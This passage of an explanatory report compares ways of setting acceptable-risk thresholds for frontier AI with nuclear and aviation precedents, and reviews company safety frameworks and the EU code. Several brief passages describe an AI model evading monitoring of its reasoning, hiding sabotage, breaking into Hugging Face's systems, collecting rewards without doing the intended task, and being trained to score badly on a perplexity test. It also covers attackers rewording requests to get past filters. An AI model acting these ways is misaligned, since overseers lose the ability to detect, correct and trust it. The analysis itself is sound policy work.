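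The NRC's history supports the objection. In 1967, F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear official, proposed a limit based on the frequency and size of radioactive releases. In 1973, American regulatory staff suggested that serious reactor accidents should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. Yet analysts had no method for calculating the overall risk of an American reactor until 1975. When the NRC's advisory committee called for numerical goals in 1979, it admitted that engineering judgment would often be the main or only basis for a decision, but thought the goals would provide a yardstick for that judgment.

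The NRC was slow to rely on such goals, however. In 1983 it adopted a set for a two-year trial and barred their use in licensing. During the trial, staff compared the goals with the agency's earlier decisions and found them generally consistent, although the result depended on how staff handled uncertainty. The final policy of 1986 was not a regulation either. This precedent is a good argument for setting AI risk limits before the data are adequate, but a much weaker one for releasing a model because an early estimate falls below the limit.

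In 1982 the NRC also proposed that a large-scale core melt should normally happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. It chose core melts because estimates of an accident's consequences were especially uncertain. Engineers could analyze a core melt without having to predict the weather, the evacuation and the later cancers, as they would to estimate deaths. The final policy omitted the figure, but the approach resembles using capability thresholds as a proxy for risk in AI.

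The comparison is weakest for deliberate misuse. The NRC left sabotage and the theft of nuclear material out of its 1983 goals because it saw no basis for measuring those risks. With AI, weapons and cyberattacks are among the main concerns. Attackers also make the arithmetic of a fault tree unreliable. If two independent filters each miss one dangerous request in 1,000, a random dangerous request has a one in a million chance of passing both. But an attacker can keep rewording a request until it gets through, then share the wording with others.

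A general-purpose model also lacks the defined operating conditions of an aircraft, whose flight manual states where and how pilots may fly it. The FAA concluded that emergency evacuations vary too much for anyone to determine the probabilities involved, so it exempted escape equipment and emergency lighting from its probability rule and requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. An AI regulator could likewise require specific safeguards wherever it has no credible estimate of the risk.

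Rapid change makes past experience less useful. Ziosi and colleagues observe that established industries judge systems against preset criteria and a stable baseline. The FAA's probability guidance has stayed the same since the 1970s. A new AI model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked, so years of safe use of the old model provide little evidence of what people could do with the new one. Aircraft software raised a milder version of this problem. In 1998 a working group advising the FAA warned that methods designed for simple systems might not adequately cover highly integrated ones. Manufacturers now supplement those methods with checks on how engineers specify, build and verify the system. These checks require a precise description of what the software should do, which is much harder to write for a model that people can ask to do almost anything.

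## Choosing how much AI risk to accept

Regulators can choose the probability in a risk threshold in four main ways. They can look at the risks people already accept, borrow a limit from another industry, weigh costs against benefits, or ask people directly what risk they would accept. For the hypothetical pandemic below, the highest acceptable yearly chance ranges from 80% to one in a billion, depending on the method.

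Stelling, Murray and colleagues argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that outsiders have trouble scrutinizing how much risk a company accepts if the company never states it. A written level also lets them see when the company later weakens its standards.

### The risks people already accept

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr argued that society finds an acceptable balance of risk and benefit by trial and error. If people keep driving, flying and skiing at known death rates, those rates show what risk they will tolerate for the benefits. Starr compared deaths per hour of exposure with the estimated value of each activity. People seemed to accept about a thousand times more risk from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones with the same benefit. Acceptable risk also rose roughly with the cube of the benefit,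 so an activity with twice the benefit could carry about eight times the risk.

An AI-assisted pandemic would be an involuntary risk, since most of its victims would never have agreed to it. If skiers accept a 1 in a million chance of death per hour, Starr's first rule would allow only about a 1 in a billion chance per hour for an equally beneficial AI model that endangers bystanders.

The main objection is that people may put up with a risk without finding it acceptable, perhaps because they don't know how large it is or have no safer alternative. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organization, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants agreed with Starr's principle that more beneficial activities could carry more risk, but they generally considered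 current risks too high, and the risks they perceived had little systematic relationship to the benefits. The sample was small and unrepresentative, but it was enough to show that existing death rates can be a poor guide to what people want.

The method is even harder to apply to frontier AI, which has no long record of catastrophes from which to calculate a death rate. People's use of chatbots doesn't show that they accept the risk of catastrophe either, because someone who stops using a chatbot gives up its benefits but remains just as exposed to a pandemic that another user causes.

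### Limits borrowed from other industries

A death from an AI-assisted attack is no less bad than a death from a reactor accident, so a regulator that allows more of one than the other should have a reason. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, would likewise require an AI company that departs significantly from other industries' norms to justify the difference, for example with a detailed cost-benefit analysis.

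But a single industry can supply several limits. Suppose a model could lead to a pandemic that kills a million people, spread evenly across a world of eight billion. Britain's nuclear limit on an individual's risk of death is 1 in 10,000 a year. Applied to everyone in the world, it would allow 800,000 expected deaths a year, and therefore an 80% yearly chance of the pandemic. This result is absurd because the limit is meant for the neighbours of a nuclear site, who are far fewer than the world's population. Britain's nuclear limit for accidents that kill 100 or more people would allow a yearly chance of only 1 in 100,000. If the permitted chance also falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit becomes 1 in a billion, because a million deaths is 10,000 times 100.

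Critics object that nuclear limits reflect the benefits of nuclear power, its alternatives and the cost of making it safer. AI could bring larger benefits, which might justify more risk, or worse disasters, which would justify less. However, when Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts in 2024 about seven possible difficulties with setting and checking thresholds, respondents agreed least with the statement that other industries' risk thresholds do not apply to AI.

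### Costs against benefits

A cost-benefit analyst puts a money value on the harm, multiplies that value by the probability of the harm, and compares the result with the benefit. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. This figure describes how much people will pay to reduce small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

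At that value, the pandemic would cost $10 trillion in lives alone. If the model brings $100 billion in benefits a year, the highest acceptable yearly chance is

p = yearly benefit ÷ loss = $100 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 1%

This allows 10,000 expected deaths a year. The table compares the result with the British nuclear limits.

| Method | Highest acceptable yearly chance | Compared with the cost-benefit answer |
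|---|---|---|
| Nuclear limit on individual risk | 80% | 80 times looser |
| Cost-benefit analysis | 1% | – |
| Nuclear limit for accidents with 100 or more deaths | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 times stricter |
| The same limit, scaled to a million deaths | 1 in a billion | 10 million times stricter |

The 1% figure is only a break-even point, at which the expected deaths cancel the whole benefit. A careful analyst would also ask whether safeguards are worth their cost. If a $1 billion safeguard halved the chance of the pandemic, it would prevent an expected loss of $50 billion a year, so the developer should install it even though the risk was already at the limit.

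The answer also depends on which benefits count. If an older, safer model could provide $90 billion of the $100 billion, the new model adds only $10 billion, and the acceptable increase in risk falls to 0.1%. A company that credits its new model with the full $100 billion could therefore justify ten times too much risk.

Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to frontier AI because the uncertainty is high and many harms are hard to express in money. One alternative they mention is robust decision making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks. Planners test each option against many plausible futures instead of relying on a single best estimate.

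Suppose experts can only say that the yearly chance of the pandemic is between 0.01% and 5%. The expected loss from a full release is then between $1 billion and $500 billion a year, so the net result could range from a gain of $99 billion to a loss of $400 billion. Now suppose that releasing the model only to vetted users would keep $60 billion of the benefit and prevent nine-tenths of the risk. The net gain would be between $10 billion and almost $60 billion. The restricted release is worse than a full release if the risk turns out to be tiny, but it is better than not releasing the model across the whole range. A regulator could choose it without settling on a single probability, although someone would still have to decide which futures are plausible.

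### Asking the public and experts

The other three methods infer what people would accept. A regulator can also ask the people who would bear the risk, as American nuclear regulators did when they consulted the public on their safety goals. Researchers can turn such opinions into numbers with a questionnaire like Fischhoff and colleagues'.

For AI, the closest equivalent is the survey by Schuett and colleagues, in which about 130 experts answered questions on how to justify risk thresholds. Of four possible bases, cost-benefit analysis had the most support, followed by expert opinion, thresholds from other industries and, last, people's preferences. There was no consensus on any particular method, but respondents preferred separate thresholds for different harms to a single threshold for all.

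The researchers also held a public consultation, but anyone could respond, so the answers don't represent the population. None of the 98 statements in the expert survey included a probability of catastrophe for respondents to accept or reject. The results can therefore guide the process of choosing a limit, but they can't be used to set its value.

Surveys that estimate risk don't measure how much risk people find acceptable. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated the probability and severity of 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. An expert who estimates a 5% chance of disaster may consider 0.001% the highest acceptable chance.

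A survey of acceptable risk would have its own problems. Few people have a clear sense of the difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, and their answers may change if the question mentions deaths in a whole country instead of the risk to one person. A majority might also accept a risk that falls mainly on other people. Panels that hear evidence and discuss it could reduce the first two problems. Schuett and colleagues' respondents preferred to have panels of stakeholders set thresholds, rather than governments or companies. A later section discusses who should set them.

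### When the harm could be human extinction

At $10 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would cost $80 quadrillion, several hundred times the world's yearly economic output. A benefit of $100 billion a year would then justify a yearly chance of killing everyone of at most 1 in 800,000. But the $10 million figure is based on small risks to people who expect the rest of the world to survive, so it probably can't be used to value the loss of everyone.

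The economist Charles Jones avoids this problem by comparing wellbeing directly. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how long a society should use an AI technology that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. In the main example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly chance of extinction. If society uses it for T years and then stops, expected wellbeing is proportional to

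e^(−0.01T) × (6 + 0.1T)

The first part is the chance of surviving T years, and the second is the wellbeing of the survivors. Jones scores present-day life at 6 and extinction at 0, based on what Americans pay to reduce their risk of death. The extra 0.1 a year comes from a logarithmic utility function, under which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing.

One more year of AI adds 0.1 to wellbeing and puts 1% of all existing wellbeing at risk. Society should stop when the two are equal:

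0.1 = 0.01 × (6 + 0.1T), so T = 40 years

By then consumption has grown 55-fold, and the chance that humanity has died out is one in three, according to Markus Academy's (2023) summary of a talk by Jones in its Princeton webinar series. For comparison, SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that American output per person doubled over the past 40 years.

The result changes sharply if extra consumption matters less to people who are already rich. Economists describe this with a coefficient of risk aversion, which is 1 for the logarithmic function. With a coefficient of 2, wellbeing in this example can never rise above 7, however much people consume. Society should then stop after about four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction. Even unlimited wealth could justify at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction, because it would raise wellbeing only from 6 to 7. Jones does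 not offer any of these figures as the right answer, since nobody can measure the parameters precisely.

A larger risk of extinction looks acceptable again if AI also extends lives, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption. If AI doubled everyone's remaining lifespan at the same quality of life, a person who cared only about their own expected years would accept any chance of extinction below 50%. Most people would probably find that repugnant.

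#### Future generations

The calculation above counts only people alive today. If another 100 billion people would otherwise live in the future, 13.5 times as many lives would be lost to extinction. Giving future people equal weight would lower the limit from 1 in 800,000 to about 1 in 11 million a year. Some philosophers reject this reasoning because they think people who never exist can't be harmed. Others accept it but worry that a guess about the number of future people then determines the result.

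Strong action can be justified without settling this dispute. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of American output per head. If the risk is spread over two decades, this could justify spending 5% of national output every year to reduce it, provided the spending works. During the Covid pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of its output to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In most of Jones's scenarios, spending at least 1% of output a year on AI risk is worthwhile even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight.

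#### Irreversibility and precaution

An expected-value calculation based only on deaths leaves out the permanence of extinction. Nobody would be left to recover or correct the mistake. A precautionary rule would therefore forbid a project until its developer had shown that the chance of extinction was extremely low, even if the expected benefits were larger than the expected harm.

The usual objection to delay is that people would die waiting for AI's benefits. If advanced AI could produce medicines that save a million people a year, a million people would die for each year of waiting. Reducing the chance of extinction by 1 in 8,000 would save the same number in expectation, so a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance by more than that. Society can also still go ahead after a delay, whereas it can't reverse an extinction. This argument for waiting is strong only if researchers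 use the year to make AI safer and a less careful developer doesn't go ahead in the meantime.

#### Risks imposed on other people

Jones's model treats humanity as a single person who enjoys all the benefits and bears all the risk. In practice, a company's shareholders and customers may gain a great deal from an AI model, while people who never use it face the same chance of extinction. Other industries sometimes set stricter limits for people who are especially exposed. Koessler and colleagues cite American oil and gas facilities, which must do this for vulnerable groups in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. But nobody can move away from the risk of extinction, and nobody could compensate the victims afterwards.

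This complaint has become more prominent as AI companies have grown more valuable. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a public statement about the risks Anthropic is taking, which now has more than 1,000 signatories. The statement came out the day before the company began selling shares to the public in November 2026, raising more than $81 billion. The Center for AI Safety led the statement and also publishes the newsletter in which the article appeared.

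Some of the most alarming estimates come from people at AI companies. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. That is about 1% a year, the same as in Jones's example and 100 times Britain's upper limit on an individual's risk from a nuclear site. Hubinger considered the risk from current models low and was worried about future superintelligence, so a limit that covered only models already on the market would leave out most of the risk he described.

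### Proposed limits for AI

Campos and colleagues recommend that developers eventually state their risk tolerance as probability times severity over a period, such as a maximum chance per year of a given amount of economic damage. Until developers can estimate severity well enough, they could describe the harm in words and attach a number to its likelihood. The researchers' example is "no more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The 10% illustrates the format, and they don't argue for it. A 10% risk every year would mean about a 65% chance of at least one such attack within ten years. The researchers think that, in principle, regulators should choose the number through a democratic process, but in the meantime they want companies to publish a figure and consult the public.

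In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, researchers at UC Berkeley propose treating a model as an intolerable risk if it raises an attacker's chance of success with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon by 25 percentage points or more at any relevant stage of the attack. For example, if a group had a 10% chance of success using only the internet, a model that raised this to 35% would reach the limit. Where experts grade attack plans instead of estimating success, the researchers apply the same 25 points to measures such as accuracy and completeness. A model would also be intolerable if it took a novice halfway to expert performance, provided the improvement was at least 10 points.

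The researchers chose a level between a barely detectable effect and a severe one. If every detectable effect counted as intolerable, developers would have a reason not to look for small ones. A model that raised novices to expert level would be severely dangerous, so the researchers wanted a margin of safety below that point. The margin matters most for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards. For similar reasons, the researchers recommend setting some thresholds without counting safeguards. They note that 25 points roughly matches a warning level that Anthropic used at the time.

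The 25-point limit applies only once somebody attempts an attack, so how strict it is depends on how often people make attempts. If one group every ten years attempted an attack that would kill a million people, a 25-point increase in its chance of success would add 2.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a successful attack, or 25,000 expected deaths a year. This is two and a half times what the cost-benefit calculation allowed. If such attempts happened only once in 10,000 years, the same increase would add 1 in 40,000 to the yearly chance. The researchers acknowledge this and say that, ideally, anyone applying their thresholds would add an explicit risk tolerance and estimates of likelihood.

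They also refuse to weigh intolerable risks against benefits, though they would let regulators do so for smaller risks. This stops a company from raising its limit whenever it develops a more profitable model. But almost any powerful model has some tiny chance of contributing to a catastrophe, so the rule can be absolute only after someone has decided how large a chance is intolerable, and that decision again requires weighing safety against benefits.

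The Berkeley group returned to the subject in June 2025 with *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025). They warned that models had started to approach the thresholds companies had set for themselves, and that someone would have to be prepared to refuse a release.

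## Thresholds in company frameworks and the EU code

For now, AI companies use the thresholds in their own safety frameworks to decide when not to release a model. Most of these thresholds describe what a model can do, and none of the frameworks compared below contains a maximum probability of catastrophe.

The table gives one threshold from each of five companies. The first row comes from version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since July 2026. The second comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company is rewriting. The last three come from 2025 frameworks, which Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may have since revised.

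| Company | Example of a threshold | What it limits | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" behind new biological or chemical weapons | Capability | The company extends its existing protections to more uses and recommends stricter ones for the whole industry |
| OpenAI | The model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with known biological or chemical weapons | Capability | No release without sufficient safeguards |
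| Google DeepMind | The model helps attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Capability, defined partly by harm | No release without an adequate safety case |
| Meta | The model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | Capability, compared with other tools | Development stops |
| xAI | The model answers 1 in 20 or more restricted questions | Observed behaviour | No release |

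### Capability thresholds and what they trigger

OpenAI sets two levels, High and Critical, for three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Before releasing a model at the High level, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of threat, for instance by helping an expert develop a new and highly dangerous pathogen. At this level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and it must "halt further development" until it has specified them.

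In OpenAI's framework, a capability triggers the safeguards, but the decision to go ahead depends on a judgement about the remaining risk. OpenAI attaches no number to that judgement, so two reviewers could agree about what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, yet disagree about whether the risk is small enough.

Two of Anthropic's four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, and a third concerns AI systems that could commit sabotage. The third depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. A model reaches it if people rely on the model heavily and give it wide access to sensitive systems, and if the model is moderately able to act on its own and hide what it is doing. The same model would stay below the threshold if the company kept it away from those systems.

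The fourth threshold concerns automated research. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling means making two years of progress in one. If better algorithms and more computing power normally amount to a ninefold increase a year, the doubled rate would be 81-fold (9 × 9). In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a constant or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Models could therefore do much of the company's research without meeting this second condition, as long as other obstacles held progress back.

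Google DeepMind's 2025 framework came closest to a risk threshold, because its definition of a dangerous capability included the expected harm. But the company gave no figure for "severe scale", so an outsider could not calculate whether a model had reached it.

Meta's framework had three levels. Meta would stop developing a model at the critical level, withhold a model that gave significant help towards a catastrophe but was not essential to it, and release a model below that level with suitable safeguards. The middle level partly made up for the narrow "uniquely enable" test, because Meta might still withhold a model even if attackers could have used another instead.

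### xAI's limits on behaviour

xAI took a different approach in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025. To release a model, it required the model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about subjects such as biological and chemical weapons. It also required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether models lie when someone puts pressure on them to do so.

These limits are easy to check, and an outsider with the same questions could repeat the test. But they imply very little about harm. Suppose an attacker needs answers to ten different restricted questions, and the model answers each attempt with a probability of 5%. With one attempt per question, the chance of getting all ten answers is

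0.05¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 10 trillion

With 100 independent attempts per question, it is

(1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰)¹⁰ ≈ 94%

The same test result can therefore mean almost complete protection or almost none, depending on how many times attackers can try. A company could reduce the number of attempts by banning suspicious users, but the 1 in 20 limit doesn't measure how well it does this.

The limit also doesn't depend on how much the model knows. A model that gives expert instructions in response to 4% of restricted questions would pass, while one that gives school textbook material in response to 10% would fail, although the first is probably more dangerous.

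The limit on dishonesty is looser still, since a model that lied in 49% of the test cases would pass. MASK is designed to tempt models to lie, so such a model wouldn't necessarily lie to ordinary users half the time. A low score wouldn't show that a model was safe, because one lie about a security flaw could do more damage than thousands of trivial ones. To turn either number into a risk threshold, xAI would have to estimate how often the behaviour leads to serious harm.

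### A model at OpenAI's Critical level

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply its highest threshold for the first time. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

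OpenAI confirmed the finding on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The company still judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm, and it released the model two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

Applying the threshold took extra computing power and delayed training. OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and estimated that its monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company also delayed until 28 August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. OpenAI was cautious partly because another of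 its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It had paused some training for two weeks in response.

It is harder to tell whether the safeguards were good enough. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI relied on other layers to catch the remaining 8.5%, including automated filters and closer monitoring of high-risk accounts. At first, it also gave only a small group of testers access for advanced cybersecurity work. *Path to Astra* contains no estimate of how likely a severe attack remained with these safeguards in place, so readers can't compare the remaining risk with any limit.

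They also can't compare it with a standard written in advance. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level, but the update was not ready in time. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was under way. In late September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described a framework for its new training practices as work in progress. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the safeguards for each stage, from isolated test environments during research to protection against misuse after release.

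OpenAI thus worked out what the Critical level required when it already had a model at that level and wanted to release it. Setting a threshold in advance is meant to prevent this. OpenAI had defined the capability in advance, but not the standard the safeguards had to meet.

### Anthropic's change of February 2026

In its policy of May 2025, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would "keep risks below acceptable levels". At the time, this promise did not depend on what its competitors did.

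In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy replaced this with two sets of measures: those the company plans to take regardless of what others do, and those it recommends for the whole industry. The industry recommendations usually take the form of a "strong argument" that a developer should be able to make. For example, the developer of a model that could help design new biological weapons should make a strong argument that using or stealing the model will not make attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

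The two sets can differ greatly. For that model, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security at roughly the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, an American research organization. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses of the model, and to share policy recommendations with governments.

#### The collective-action argument

Anthropic's main reason is that the total risk depends on several developers. If one paused to improve its safeguards while the others carried on, the public would still face the danger from the other models and, in Anthropic's words, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, so its pause could leave the world less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation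 had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement of the new policy. It had expected that crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but it was unclear whether its models had crossed one. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available by the time such a trial ends.

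Meanwhile, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and no single company could implement some of the safeguards that the old policy might have required. RAND considered its highest security level, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the old promise by defining the future safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

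#### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations. If it has a clear lead over its competitors, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its leading competitors can make such arguments, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

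Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. In that case, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing". Both promises also apply only to models that reach the automated research threshold. For example, neither would apply to a model that could help attackers design a new pathogen but could not replace the company's researchers.

#### The reply to the argument

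Every leading developer can make the collective-action argument at once, each pointing to the others as the reason it can't stop, even if all would prefer to stop together. The argument also depends on the assumption that one company's safeguards achieve little while a rival's are weak. Williams and colleagues doubt this, partly because attackers may not find it easy to switch to the rival's model.

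The argument that Anthropic would lose influence if it paused is harder to answer, because it doesn't depend on attackers switching between models. But it is also hard to test. Anthropic, which earns a great deal of money from staying ahead, has to forecast how much safety research it would do in that position and whether that research would outweigh the risk from its own models.

Anthropic's old policy never attached a probability to "acceptable levels", so the company could have kept its promise by deciding that a higher risk was acceptable. The new policy is at least open about the conflict. But the old, unconditional promise gave employees and outsiders a reason to demand that the company stop, and the phrase "strong argument" gives them weaker grounds for that demand. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and would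 like outside bodies to decide which arguments are adequate.

Other companies have kept similar flexibility. OpenAI may lower its requirements if it can rigorously confirm that a competitor has released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind also warned in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the protections might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

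### The EU code's tiers and its rule on proceeding

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, includes a rule that resembles Anthropic's old promise. The code gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

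Measure 4.1 of that chapter requires a company to explain how it decides whether a model's risk is acceptable. For each major risk, the company must define a series of measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities. It may also use other measures, such as the model's behaviour or an estimate of risk. The model must not yet have reached at least one of these tiers. The company must justify its choice of tiers and explain how it uses them, with a safety margin (discussed in a later section), to reach a decision.

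Measure 4.2 allows a company to develop, sell or use a model only if it has found the risk acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable, or the company can foresee that it soon will be, the company must reduce it before proceeding. It can add safeguards and assess the model again, restrict access, or withdraw the model. The rule has no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful. A signatory that relies on the collective-action argument in its own policy would therefore still need to show under the code that the risk from its model is acceptable.

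OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which summarizes how the company complies with the code and with California's SB 53, describes the tiers for cyberattacks. A model in the first tier gives about as much help as public sources, or some material help with known methods. In the second, it removes obstacles that keep small groups from attacking on a large scale. In the third, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction.

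The third tier has almost the same wording as the Critical threshold that Astra reached. If OpenAI applies the two consistently, Astra is already in the highest tier for cyberattacks, and the company needs a fourth tier because the code requires one that the model has not reached. Without such a tier, further increases in the model's ability would not trigger anything.

The tiers for loss of control describe a model's independence and its ability to deceive. A model in the second tier can reliably evade several methods of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. It has not yet defined any for harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, although the code requires every signatory to assess that risk. The company thinks monitoring after release addresses manipulation better than testing beforehand.

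OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels". It also says it estimates the probability and severity of three of the four risks, but its framework includes neither the estimates nor the acceptable levels. The code does not set a level either. A company can follow Measure 4.2 whether it accepts a high or low risk, provided that it can justify its choice. How strict the rule is in practice depends on whether regulators accept weak justifications. A later section examines their powers.

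### How outside researchers scored the frameworks

In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues published an assessment of twelve companies' safety frameworks, which followed from the Seoul commitments. They scored each framework against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

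Risk tolerance was among the weakest areas. Companies generally did not state in numbers how much risk they would accept, so the researchers could not check whether the companies' capability thresholds and safeguards would keep risk below that level. Most companies also failed to specify a capability level at which they would pause development, or a systematic way to look for unidentified risks.

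The low scores don't show that the companies' models were dangerous. A company can be more careful than its framework requires, or have an excellent framework and ignore it. The criteria also come from industries with much better data on failures, and some companies may have left out numbers because they could not defend them. But a lack of data is a weaker excuse for omitting a tolerance than for omitting an estimate. A company can decide to accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe before it knows how to measure that chance, just as American nuclear regulators discussed numerical limits before they could calculate a reactor's risk.

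Anthropic published its new policy after the assessment. The company now has to explain in regular reports whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, but it still has not said how large a risk the benefits could justify.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

If each company hesitates to stop alone, an agreement could require all of them to stop at the same point. OpenAI's leaders proposed something similar in November 2026. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, called for industry-wide limits with a common measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, suggested that AI developers agree on how far their models may surpass people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would need safeguards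 in place before each increase in capability.

The common measure would be perplexity, at least in part. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) explains that it gauges how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A tester shows the model a passage one piece at a time and records the probability, p, that the model gave to each piece that actually came next. For a passage of N pieces, the perplexity is

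(1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

If a passage has four pieces and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely options. A better model has a lower perplexity, so the limit would be a minimum. For example, developers might agree not to go below 3.5 until they had shown that their safeguards were ready for a model of that ability.

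Perplexity has some advantages over the thresholds that companies use now. It is a single number, and testers could calculate it for every company's models from the same text, without interpreting a phrase like "meaningful assistance". It also measures the trained model itself, whereas a limit on training compute would miss a model that became more capable through better algorithms.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic published. He gave the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

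Two models that predict text equally well may differ greatly in how well they use tools or carry out a long task. Average performance at predicting text is also a weak indicator of particular dangers. Virology, for example, makes up a tiny part of ordinary text, so a large improvement in it would hardly change the average.

A limit on perplexity would also give companies a reason to want a worse score, whereas they usually want their models to do well on tests. A developer could, for instance, train a model to predict ordinary text badly while preserving its skill at programming.

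Reinforcement learning can make a model better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a company at the limit could use it to keep making its model more capable. More of this training could also bring new risks. OpenAI warns that models may learn to collect rewards without doing what their developers intended, and the training it paused in August was reinforcement learning.

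These objections are strongest against a limit based on perplexity alone, which OpenAI did not propose. Developers could combine perplexity with tests of hacking, biology and independent research, and treat low perplexity as a reason to run those tests, much as regulators use training compute. But no one has yet shown how much a given fall in perplexity raises the chance of a catastrophe, so a limit of 3.5 would be no easier to justify than 3 or 4.

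## Turning a limit on harm into a limit on capability

To justify a capability threshold, a developer has to estimate how much harm a model at the threshold would cause. This requires a risk model, which puts numbers on the path from the model's abilities to the harm. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), researchers have often described these paths in one project and estimated the numbers in another. A developer needs both, because without probabilities it can't compare the path it has described with a limit on harm.

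### From a limit on catastrophes to a test score

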